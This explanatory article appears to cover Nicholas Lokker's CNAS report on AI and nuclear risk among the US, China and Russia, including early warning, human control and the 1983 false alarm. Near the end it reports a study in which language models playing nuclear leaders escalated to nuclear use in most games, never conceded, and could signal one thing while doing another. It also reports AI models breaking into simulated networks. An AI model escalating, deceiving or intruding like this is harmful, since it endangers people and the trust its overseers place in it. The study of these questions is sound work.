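# Nicholas Lokker on AI, Nuclear Risk and the Rivalry of the United States, China and Russia

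## Who is Nicholas Lokker, and what has he written about AI and nuclear weapons?

Nicholas (Nick) Lokker analyses Russia and European security at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and foreign policy think tank in Washington. He and three co-authors wrote the CNAS report *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), about the dangers that could arise as the United States, China and Russia build artificial intelligence into their militaries while renewing or enlarging their nuclear arsenals. *Averting AI Armageddon* uses the term "AI-nuclear nexus" for the points where military AI and nuclear weapons affect each other.

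Lokker came to this subject from European politics. According to his CNAS staff profile, *Nicholas Lokker*, he earned a BA in political science and romance languages at Duke and an MA in European studies at Georgetown. He then worked for the Center for European Policy Analysis, another Washington think tank; the European Parliamentary Research Service, which briefs members of the European Parliament; and the American Institute for Contemporary German Studies. He speaks French and Spanish, and some German and Russian.

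At CNAS, Lokker has worked in the Transatlantic Security Program, which covers Europe, Russia and NATO, and the AI report's page lists him as a research associate there. CNAS runs a separate program on technology. Much of his other writing concerns the enlargement of the European Union, sanctions on Russian energy and American aid to Ukraine. The European Leadership Network (ELN), a London think tank that has published his essays, lists a similar focus on its author page, *Nicholas Lokker*, naming European integration, Russian foreign policy and transatlantic relations. Neither organisation lists AI among his subjects.

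### The publications

Lokker's work on nuclear weapons starts with Russia. *Assessing the Evolving Russian Nuclear Threat*, which CNAS published on October 31, 2023, examines how the invasion of Ukraine changed Moscow's nuclear rhetoric, exercises and forces. Lokker is the third author, after Andrea Kendall-Taylor, who directs the Transatlantic Security Program, and Michael Kofman, a specialist on the Russian military. The fourth is Heli Hautala, who came to CNAS from the Finnish foreign service.

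On January 13, 2025, the ELN published an essay that Lokker wrote alone, *In Russia’s perceived war with the West, arms control is collateral damage* (Lokker, 2025). It explains why Moscow has been abandoning its arms control agreements and does not mention AI.

*Averting AI Armageddon* followed a month later, on February 13, 2025. Its first author is Jacob Stokes, deputy director of the CNAS program on the Indo-Pacific, who works mainly on China. His co-authors are Lokker, Kendall-Taylor and Colin Kahl of Stanford University, who was undersecretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. They argue that AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war depends on how militaries design and use it. CNAS aimed the report at foreign policy generalists. The authors describe their method as synthesis of separate bodies of work on AI, nuclear forces and the three countries, so readers should expect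 recommendations to American policymakers but no new experiments or data.

The 2025 report belongs to a CNAS series on military AI in American competition with China and Russia. Stokes, Alexander Sullivan and Noah Greene wrote an earlier report on China, *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (July 2023), and Samuel Bendett wrote the series' dedicated study of Russian AI, *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (April 2024). Lokker did not co-write either. The 2025 report covers both countries and adds nuclear weapons.

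### What a reader can attribute to him

CNAS does not say which of the four authors drafted which part of the AI report. Its press release, *The AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), credits every argument to "the authors." CNAS also marked the launch with an episode of its podcast Brussels Sprouts, *Averting AI Armageddon with Colin Kahl and Jacob Stokes* (2025). Kahl and Stokes were the guests, and Kendall-Taylor was one of the two hosts. CNAS did not name Lokker among the participants.

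Lokker's expertise on Russia is only weak evidence that he wrote the passages on Russia, because Kendall-Taylor is also a Russia specialist and led the 2023 report on Russia's nuclear threats. The order of names is not alphabetical, and it does not seem to follow rank, because Stokes comes before a former undersecretary of defense. It may reflect how much each person contributed, which would make Lokker's share the smallest, but CNAS has not confirmed that.

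Lokker put his name to the whole report, so it is fair to say that he and his co-authors hold its positions, but it would go too far to credit him personally with the framework or any one recommendation. CNAS (2025) takes no institutional positions and treats its publications as the views of their authors alone. The ELN essay makes an argument about nuclear weapons that is certainly Lokker's own, but it does not discuss AI.

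### Deterrence and the fear of a first strike

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by making it clear that an attacker would lose more than it could gain. Nuclear powers deter each other by threatening to retaliate. Strategists call the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability. It depends more on how many weapons would survive the attack than on how many a country has to begin with. A country with 600 warheads in a few known depots might lose nearly all of them in a surprise attack, while a country with 60 warheads on a submarine that nobody can find could still destroy the attacker's largest cities. Nuclear powers therefore hide missiles at sea, move them around on trucks, or keep them ready to launch from their silos before incoming warheads arrive.

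Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first or in racing to build more weapons. It exists when every nuclear power trusts its second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If one country comes to believe that its rival could find and destroy most of its missiles, it has a reason in a crisis to fire before it loses them. The rival can work this out, and so has a reason to fire even earlier. This pressure can build even if neither government wants a war. In peacetime, the same fear pushes both to add weapons so that enough will survive.

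Russian planners already have similar worries. *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, traces part of the current change in Russian strategy to a perceived growth in American capacity for "counterforce" attacks, meaning conventional and nuclear attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces. This perception gives Moscow a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons, whatever the United States could actually achieve. AI could similarly weaken a government's trust in its second strike just by seeming able to expose hidden missiles.

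### From two leading nuclear powers to three

For most of the nuclear age, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, could each size their forces mainly against one opponent. China's emergence as a third large nuclear power complicates that planning. American planners may want enough surviving warheads to deter Russia and China at once, in case the two act together or one takes advantage of a war with the other. Russia and China would each see an American force of that size as a bigger threat. The AI report describes the new three-sided order as more volatile than the old one and points to growing coordination between Beijing and Moscow.

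China still has far fewer nuclear warheads than Russia or the United States. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 warheads available for military use in January 2026. Russia had about 4,400 and China about 620. Russia and the United States together had around 83 percent of the total, which leaves about 3,700 for the United States.

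Some counts are higher because they include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Breaking Defense (2025), a defence news site, gave totals of 5,177 for the United States and 5,459 for Russia with these included. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the Russian total at about 5,420, including roughly 1,020 retired warheads.

China's nuclear arsenal is probably the fastest-growing of the nine, though it grew only from about 600 warheads to about 620 in the year to January 2026. The Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, consider such growth feasible but uncertain, and they give reasons to treat official figures with care. They can reproduce the Pentagon's present estimate of over 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos that China is still filling.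 American projections have also been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon's estimate was still in the low 200s. An earlier Pentagon projection of about 1,500 warheads by 2035 has been absent from its annual reports since 2023. Even that number would be less than half of the present American stockpile, and Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that China's expansion will lead to parity.

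Whether China is a nuclear "peer" is therefore disputed. RUSI uses the word, as do some American officials, who have answered the objection about numbers by saying that the stockpile is the wrong measure. Lieutenant General Thomas Bussiere, then deputy head of the command in charge of American nuclear forces, said in 2021 that what counts is which forces a country has fielded and in what posture. This argument has some merit, since by Kristensen and Korda's estimate China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and it may have placed up to 34 warheads with operational forces.

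China also differs from Russia and the United States in how it deploys its warheads. It appears to keep nearly all of them apart from their launchers, while the other two hold almost all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert on ballistic missiles worldwide.

The AI report and its press release differ slightly on how far the shift has gone. In the report, the authors write that the two-power order "has given way" to a three-power one, while the press release's wording is "has started to give way". The 2026 estimates fit the second wording better. China has not caught up, but once Beijing can count on hitting back after an attack, Washington must still take into account retaliation from two opponents.

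Outside estimates are also likely to become less reliable. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia had already stopped sharing data under it. The last declaration, from September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads. Russia has indicated it will keep to the old limits for now, and the United States has rejected its offer of a mutual arrangement. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that if Russia stopped observing the limits, it could in theory increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent by loading more warheads onto existing missiles, submarines and bombers, though this could take years for the land-based missiles.

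### From first warning to launch order

A surviving warhead deters an adversary only if a leader can learn of an attack in time and get an order through to the crew. Both tasks depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links, people and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* divides NC3 into early warning, decision-making and force deployment.

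A missile attack would unfold roughly like this. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors soon after launch. Ground radars pick up the missiles later in flight and show more clearly where they are heading. Duty officers compare the two and judge whether the warning is real, then pass it to senior commanders, who brief the head of state on the attack and the responses the military has prepared. If the leader decides to launch, a coded order goes out, and crews check the code before they fire. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast can take much less. After detection, checking and briefing, the leader may have only a few minutes to decide.

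The rules for that decision differ by country. An American president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. In Russia, Kristensen and colleagues report, only President Vladimir Putin, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff are believed to have the briefcases that can authorise nuclear use, and one of the other two must cosign Putin's order. Russian missiles in silos and on submarines can launch within minutes, and Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists "reliable data" on a ballistic missile attack among the conditions for nuclear use. Moscow could therefore respond before anything had exploded, which makes the reliability of that data very important. China is still developing an early-warning system. Kristensen and Korda think this system and the few warheads China may now deploy would strengthen its second strike.

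Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) can fail in two opposite ways. If officers accept a false alarm, every later step, including the leader's decision, is based on it. A broken link can leave a country unable to retaliate even though its missiles are intact, so an attack on satellites or communications can look like the start of a nuclear war.

Kristensen and Korda write that machine learning already contributes to the development and operation of many of these systems. Experts assume, they write, that it is used mainly for support work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, running training simulators and routinely monitoring nuclear forces. They contrast this with riskier uses in targeting, crisis advice and launch authority. However, every nuclear-armed state keeps its NC3 highly secret, so outsiders cannot check whether AI is in practice used mainly for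 support.

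## How does "Averting AI Armageddon" say AI could change the risk of nuclear war?

In *Averting AI Armageddon*, Lokker and his co-authors describe several ways military AI could raise the risk of nuclear war. According to CNAS's summary, their framework covers four military uses of AI, three areas where those uses involve nuclear weapons, and three factors that determine how dangerous a given case is.

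The four uses are classification, analysis and prediction, generative AI, and autonomy. Classification models sort data into types, for instance by labelling a hot spot in a satellite image as a rocket launch or a forest fire. Analytic and predictive models find patterns and estimate what will happen, such as when a radar part will wear out or which road a missile truck will take. Generative AI produces text, images or computer code, and a staff officer might use it to summarize a night's intelligence reports on one page. Autonomy means a machine carries out a task without a person directing each step, as an undersea drone might when following a submarine.

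"Averting AI Armageddon" sorts cases by the part of the nuclear order that AI affects: NC3, the nuclear balance, or the conventional forces entangled with nuclear ones. It uses these categories rather than types of AI because the same type can affect nuclear risk in different ways. A classifier that recognises missile trucks, for example, could help a country test its own camouflage or help an enemy destroy the trucks. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) use almost the same division in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The earlier CNAS report on China (CNAS, 2023) instead used five "pathways" to conflict, including uncrewed systems and surveillance.

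The framework can help an official decide what to ask about a proposed system, but the summary of "Averting AI Armageddon" doesn't forecast how likely a nuclear war is. Better evidence would have been hard to find. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) writes that militaries are too early in putting AI into nuclear systems for anyone to measure the effect. He finds logical arguments on both sides and no data that could settle the question.

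### AI inside nuclear command, control and communications

Early warning is the clearest example of how AI in NC3 could go wrong. A military that wants faster warning might train a model to recognise missile launches. Horowitz points out that there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train the model on simulated ones. If the simulations leave out some unusual but harmless event, the model could label it as an attack with high confidence. An adversary or a third party might also hack the model or feed it false signals.

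The same speed could also make war less likely. When a leader has only minutes to decide, it helps a good deal if software recognises a launch, or rules one out, a minute sooner. Horowitz argues that this extra time could ease the pressure to act on a false warning. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) similarly argues that well-designed AI could strengthen deterrence through better detection and more resilient second-strike forces.

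Militaries also have strong reasons to be careful with AI, because they want their weapons to work and to stay under their leaders' control. Horowitz reports that the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems is already a main obstacle to the American military adopting it. He therefore thinks a nuclear power is unlikely to fully automate its early warning, though one that feared losing its leadership to a surprise attack might be more tempted.

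At a workshop that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) described in 2025, one presenter rated AI for logistics and predictive maintenance as low-risk. Presenters worried more about outputs meant to support a rapid decision than about outputs that people can check without time pressure. By that standard, the same model could be fairly safe in a monthly review of radar faults but dangerous in the ten minutes after an alarm. The attendees knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to NC3, so officials who accept the CNAS framework still lack a way to score a system against it.

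The boundary of NC3 is also hard to define. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and a great many other military networks and sensors feed into the nuclear enterprise or could connect to it. A model that a military bought for ordinary intelligence work could therefore affect a nuclear warning even if no one had decided to put AI into nuclear command.

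### Could AI expose hidden nuclear forces?

"Averting AI Armageddon" uses the category of the nuclear balance to cover nuclear forces themselves, and above all whether they could survive an attack. The CNAS press release gives this category a broader name, "broader challenges to strategic stability." The best-known worry is that AI could help an attacker find the missile trucks and submarines that make retaliation certain.

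On land, drones could watch for mobile launchers over long periods while algorithms combined their images with other intelligence to follow the launchers in near real time. At sea, a navy could place sensors in narrow passages that submarines must cross, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Horowitz describes both possibilities and cites Task Force Ocean as an example of work in progress. This US Office of Naval Research program set out to build ocean datasets and train software to track better than people do.

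Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that such tools will end nuclear deterrence. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Lalwani said a state would have to pinpoint all of its rival's nuclear weapons, including those on submarines and mobile launchers, to carry out what strategists call a "splendid first strike."

Destroying every launcher is hard even when each attempt is very likely to succeed. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying all 100 is roughly 37 percent (0.99^100). But a breakthrough in sensing might expose many launchers at once, in which case the attempts would not be independent and the attacker's odds would be better.

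Physics and countermeasures also favour the side that hides. As *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* summarises their case, AI could plausibly help combine sensor data and recognise missile trucks, but the ocean is vast and noisy, and the trucks' owner can use decoys, camouflage, tunnels and movement by night, or attack the satellites looking for them. Horowitz adds that a truck may move after an attacker locates it, before the attacker can send its position to a weapon and the weapon can arrive. He also doubts that undersea drones can track submarines soon, because small vehicles carry little power and communicate poorly under water. Even monitoring British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that progress in batteries and miniature electronics would matter as much as progress in AI.

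AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the opposing side but lists much the same requirements. An attacker must find and destroy the submarines within minutes, find and destroy the mobile launchers, and prevent launch on warning, in which the defender fires back on sensor evidence before any warhead has landed. The Foundation for American Innovation's version of the article calls a truly successful strike "nearly impossible to pull off" because attackers don't know where the targets are and lack missiles that are fast and precise enough. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a country with a large lead in AI could one day overcome all these obstacles at once.

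The answer could depend on how fast AI speeds up other sciences. An OpenAI paper presents a thought experiment in which AI makes undersea sensing research advance ten times faster by 2030. Ten years at that pace would bring a century's worth of progress by 2040. Before the last of the twelve planned US Columbia-class submarines made its first deployment, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The scenario exposes a weakness in the reassuring view, which is based on today's sensors and batteries even though submarines serve for decades. Horowitz likewise accepts that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume.

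For now, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger argument in doubting that AI can make a disarming strike work. But a government might still lose confidence in its second strike. SIPRI warns that such a state may diversify its nuclear forces or adopt launch on warning, which makes a false alarm far more dangerous. Horowitz expects the states that trust their second strike least to take the greatest risks with AI. If he is right, an American program to track submarines could push a nervous rival to automate even if the program never found one.

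AI could also make retaliatory forces more secure. Uncrewed aircraft or submarines could stay out for months, which might reassure a country that has only a few nuclear platforms. Most governments would probably object to the loss of control, and the US Air Force chose to keep a crew on its new B-21 bomber for nuclear missions. Software that tests camouflage or plans less predictable patrol routes would provide some of the same security without removing the crew.

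### Entanglement with conventional war

Entanglement is the overlap between conventional and nuclear forces, which means that a conventional attack can threaten nuclear forces or appear to. Suppose the United States and China were fighting over Taiwan, and American commanders used AI to identify and destroy the communications links that direct China's conventional missiles. If those links also carried nuclear orders, China would see its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons shrink and could not easily tell whether the United States intended this.

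This example does not require AI in any country's nuclear command. SIPRI (2025) makes the same point in its work on escalation, which focuses on AI that advises commanders in conventional war and on autonomous weapons that could hit nuclear forces. An agreement to keep AI out of NC3 would not prevent a nuclear war from starting this way.

Cyberattacks could also affect the risk of nuclear war. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that the US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its operations against Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026. These cases show that cyber operations have become a normal part of American military action, but they reveal little about how a nuclear power would react to one, because neither Iran nor Venezuela had nuclear weapons. SIPRI adds that AI could give weaker states, including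 some without nuclear weapons, new ways to disrupt a stronger country's systems, and that nuclear powers have begun to account for advanced conventional threats in their doctrines.

AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war by speeding up conventional war. A government that fears losing before it can think through its nuclear options might move to launch on warning, or give commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz points out, however, that nuclear powers already plan for sudden conventional defeat, so faster war would worsen an existing problem. He makes an exception for command systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, since an attack on these could endanger nuclear weapons even in a purely conventional war.

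"Averting AI Armageddon" describes a possible benefit of AI that protects satellites and networks. If an attacker no longer expects to be able to disable a communications satellite, it has less reason to try, and the satellite's owner has less reason to interpret interference as the start of a nuclear attack.

### What makes one use more dangerous than another

"Averting AI Armageddon" identifies three factors that set the level of risk: the role of humans, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attackers or defenders. The role of humans raises enough problems to need separate treatment.

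A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. Warning centres guard against this by using separate sources. For example, duty officers compare satellite data with radar data. If the same AI program processes both streams, the sources are no longer fully separate, even though every sensor is still in place.

An example with invented numbers, which do not come from the CNAS report, illustrates how large the effect could be. Suppose a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, for unrelated reasons. Both will give one on the same check about once in a million checks (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). Now suppose one AI program processes both feeds and, once in 1,000 checks, wrongly marks both as showing an attack. The rate of joint false alarms rises to about one in 1,000 checks. At one check a minute, officers would go from one joint false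 alarm about every two years to more than one a day.

In this example, the sensors work as well as before, and the officers still see two confirmations. To get back near the old rate, engineers would have to build a program that makes this error less than once in a million checks, or let officers read each sensor without the program. Simulated attacks are poor evidence of such a low error rate. FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that the opacity of large models can let malicious exploits spread unnoticed and that growing complexity will make the models harder to debug.

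The offense-defense balance describes whether a technology helps the attacker or the defender more. An advantage for the attacker increases the fear of a first strike. AI has no single effect on this balance. It can help a navy search for submarines, but it can also help the submarines avoid detection, and the side it helps more may differ between submarine warfare and computer networks.

Cyber operations have changed most since "Averting AI Armageddon" was written. In April 2026 an AI model beat the small, weakly defended test network of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, for the first time. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) then reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. That network had no deliberately planted way in, but it had no active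 defenders either, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

These results show that AI-enabled cyberattacks are already possible, which strengthens the case in "Averting AI Armageddon" for treating them as a nuclear issue. They do not establish that an AI model could break into a nuclear command network, which would have guards, secret designs and in some cases no connection to outside systems. AI has also helped defenders. Anthropic (October 2026), in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, described how its model Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries.

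Whether AI helps attackers or defenders of NC3 more may depend on how quickly each can use new tools. An attacker can try a new model the day it comes out, while the owner of a nuclear system must test every change carefully. The United States is also replacing old analog equipment in its NC3 with digital systems, which FAS's *On the Precipice* predicts will bring more speed and resilience but also "unprecedented vulnerabilities." Attackers could have the advantage for at least some years.

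### American and Chinese forces

*Averting AI Armageddon* applies its framework to the United States, China and Russia. It stresses that China's arsenal is growing and becoming technically more sophisticated while Beijing brings AI into its military. A StratNews Global article about the report, *Study Flags Perils Of Mixing AI With Nuclear Weapons*, gives more detail. For China, it mentions AI for military decision-making and hypersonic weapons, which are fast, manoeuvring missiles. For the United States, it lists Project Maven, which uses AI for intelligence and targeting; Replicator, a program to field large numbers of cheap drones; and CJADC2, an effort to link the sensors and forces of all the military services.

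According to the article, the Pentagon is integrating AI into nuclear command under CJADC2. FAS describes a looser connection, in which the people modernising American NC3 must align their work with the broader CJADC2 initiative. The article is therefore weak evidence that AI already has a role in American nuclear command.

The Arms Control Association reports that China's government, in a white paper on arms control, said in general terms that it was improving early warning, command and control, rapid response and the survivability of its nuclear forces, and blamed the United States for "severe threats" to strategic stability. AI could contribute to each of these improvements. In a policy brief on Chinese debates, Yuan (2026) finds interest in military AI for uses ranging from NC3 and decision-making to autonomous nuclear weapons systems, along with discussion of the risks.

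Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more strategic weapons. Each also reacts to the others' AI. Chinese analysts cited by the Jamestown Foundation see American use of AI in NC3 as a threat to China's second-strike capability, even where Washington might see it as a way to make its own command system more reliable. They expect China to respond by making its nuclear forces more mobile and better able to penetrate defences. That would give American planners more reason to want AI that can find those forces.

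## What would it take to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions?

*Averting AI Armageddon* counts the role of humans among the factors that determine how dangerous a military use of AI is. According to CNAS, Lokker and his co-authors want American policymakers to set policy and technical criteria for "exactly how and when" a human should be in the loop. They want these criteria to cover all nuclear-related processes, which include much more than the order to launch.

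A human is in the loop when a system cannot act until a person approves. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, an air-defence battery that waits for an officer's approval before each shot has a human in the loop, while one that fires unless the officer cancels has a human on the loop. Su and colleagues warn that a government promising "human control" may mean either, or something else. They add that governments have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight.

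### From the sensor to the president

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, describes the launch decision as the end of a long process. Writing for the Arms Control Association, he lists the five functions of nuclear command in American doctrine: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces that carry it out. A rule about who orders a launch covers only a small part of that process.

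When a satellite detects a hot spot over a missile field, software could filter the signal before duty officers see it, separating rocket launches from fires and reflections. If the software wrongly discards a real launch, the officers never learn that there was anything to judge, and if it lets a false alarm through, they start from a screen that shows an attack.

The officers then check the warning against other sensors. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, expects AI to automate more of this vetting, which happens before anyone informs military and political leaders. AI might also distinguish between types of attack. A model that ranked the possible explanations could put "limited strike on missile silos" first and "sensor fault" fourth, where a hurried officer might not look.

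Finally, commanders brief the president. A program could condense the evidence to a page and compare possible responses, leaving out those it scored poorly. The president would still decide, but software would have influenced what attack the president believed was coming, how certain it seemed and which responses the president could consider.

AI could also affect the decision from outside this chain. An analyst might use a chatbot to draft an assessment of Russian intentions weeks before a crisis, and nuclear planners might rely on that assessment without knowing a chatbot was used. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

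Experts disagree about whether AI is already part of NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate it directly. But FAS's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that AI is already in parts of these systems, mainly early warning and signals processing. The disagreement is probably about definitions. FAS includes "classic" AI, meaning programs that follow rules people wrote, which militaries have used since the Cold War. Any criteria for human control would first have to specify which software they cover.

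### The false alarm of 1983

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites signaled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the sensors. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, knew the system was new and doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He judged the alarm false and did not report it to his superiors as an attack.

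Petrov had no authority to launch weapons. If he had reported an attack, Soviet leaders would still have decided themselves how to respond. They could therefore have kept a promise of human control over launch and still started a nuclear war over a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds. The human judgement that mattered was Petrov's when he vetted the warning, a step that Saltini expects AI to automate further.

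The outcome also depended heavily on who was on duty. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, points out that another officer might well have trusted the system. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation asks what Petrov would have done if a modern AI system had shown him dozens of high-confidence alerts at once. But a better system might have recognised the reflections and never raised the alarm.

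The Soviet computer gave its warning the highest confidence rating. Such a rating can show how closely a signal resembles a launch, which is not the same as the probability of an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gives a top-confidence false alarm once every five years, and that the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year. Over 5,000 years there would be about 1,000 false alarms and five real ones, so only about one alarm in 200 would be real. A real attack would be more likely in a severe crisis, and an officer has to allow for that too, but a score based on the satellite image alone can't reflect it.

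### Why a person who can say no may not

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Participants at the FAS workshop pointed to considerable research showing that people follow a machine's instructions even when they can see reasons not to. They also worried that officers would lose skills they no longer practised. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is no safeguard, because nobody can stay attentive for long with so little to do.

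Lack of time makes this worse. An officer who must approve 1,000 recommended targets in an eight-hour day has less than 30 seconds for each. Nuclear decisions can be just as rushed. During the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. In that time, a person can approve or refuse a recommendation but can hardly investigate it.

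Telling officers to distrust the machine would not solve the problem, because they might then dismiss a warning of a real attack. Horowitz suggests, more hopefully, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the known risks of AI could make decision-makers more careful about where they use it. That seems plausible for governments choosing equipment in peacetime, but their caution would help much less once an officer had to use the equipment they had bought.

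Useful criteria would therefore have to cover officers' working conditions as well as their authority. They might require that officers can read the satellite and radar data without the AI program and regularly practise with deliberately wrong outputs. FAS participants thought AI most useful where the stakes are low, success is easy to measure and real data exist. Early warning of a nuclear attack involves high stakes and lacks real data.

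FAS also recommends comparing AI with other ways of giving leaders more time. A government that trusts its submarines to survive an attack could drop its plans to launch on warning and wait for better evidence. AI might shorten the time leaders have to decide, because faster analysis can lead everyone to act faster.

### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. In a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that year, France, Britain and the United States similarly promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" matters because it could extend the promise to early warning, and therefore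 to a job like Petrov's. However, the joint paper does not mention AI.

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment on November 16, 2024. According to Saltini, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Under that wording, China could still use AI to filter its missile warnings. Saltini found no similar statement from Russia. Russian experts broadly agree that human judgement should and will remain central to nuclear use, but they cannot commit their government.

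The US State Department's draft of a political declaration on military AI included the broader promise of human control over actions "informing" nuclear decisions, but the Arms Control Association notes that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons at all. Similar language returned in the non-binding Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit on military AI. France, Britain, the United States and Pakistan endorsed the blueprint.

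Attendees at the FAS workshop in February 2025 observed that four of the five main nuclear powers had made political statements in favour of human control, but they found no agreement on what this means in practice. Criteria like those Lokker and his co-authors propose would make the American promise more precise.

Saltini points out that even if all five governments promised to keep humans in control, outsiders would have no simple way to check compliance. A rival might suspect that another country had connected its warning sensors directly to its missiles, and that suspicion could be dangerous even if it were wrong.

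### Would a leader hand over the decision?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to AI. Elected leaders would face a public outcry, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up control. Militaries also have little need for AI for this, because they aim most nuclear weapons at large targets chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none for projects using AI in nuclear decisions.

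This makes it look unlikely that states will deliberately hand nuclear decisions to AI. According to AI Frontiers, arms racing, miscalculation and speed are greater dangers. Deepfakes, for example, have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers.

Lokker warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut decision time to less than ten minutes, from 15 to 30. A country with good warning satellites may lose less time, because the satellites can detect the heat of the rockets that launch these weapons, but confirmation from ground radar would still come late.

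The article is less convincing when it says that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. An AI system could mislead a president by shaping that judgement through the warning, the ranking of explanations and the list of options. The president might not know that AI had been involved.

Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, study this problem for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Members of NTI's science and technology advisory group worried that a human in the loop might be "necessary but insufficient," because AI and other technologies can make the information people depend on less reliable. The team then interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology about risks and opportunities.

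Experts interviewed by Shaw and colleagues also said that an adversary could target the people who run nuclear forces. Data from phones and apps could identify these people and reveal their routines. AI could then help the adversary send each of them tailored messages, on personal accounts that nobody else monitors, to deceive, harass or blackmail them. The experts also saw benefits in AI, including greater confidence in attack warnings. Shaw and colleagues present a range of answers rather than a consensus, so the number of interviews does not show how widely the experts share any one concern.

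### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Much of the recent publicity about AI and nuclear war came from a study at King's College London, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

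On every turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases simulated accidents escalated GPT-5.2's less extreme nuclear choices to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

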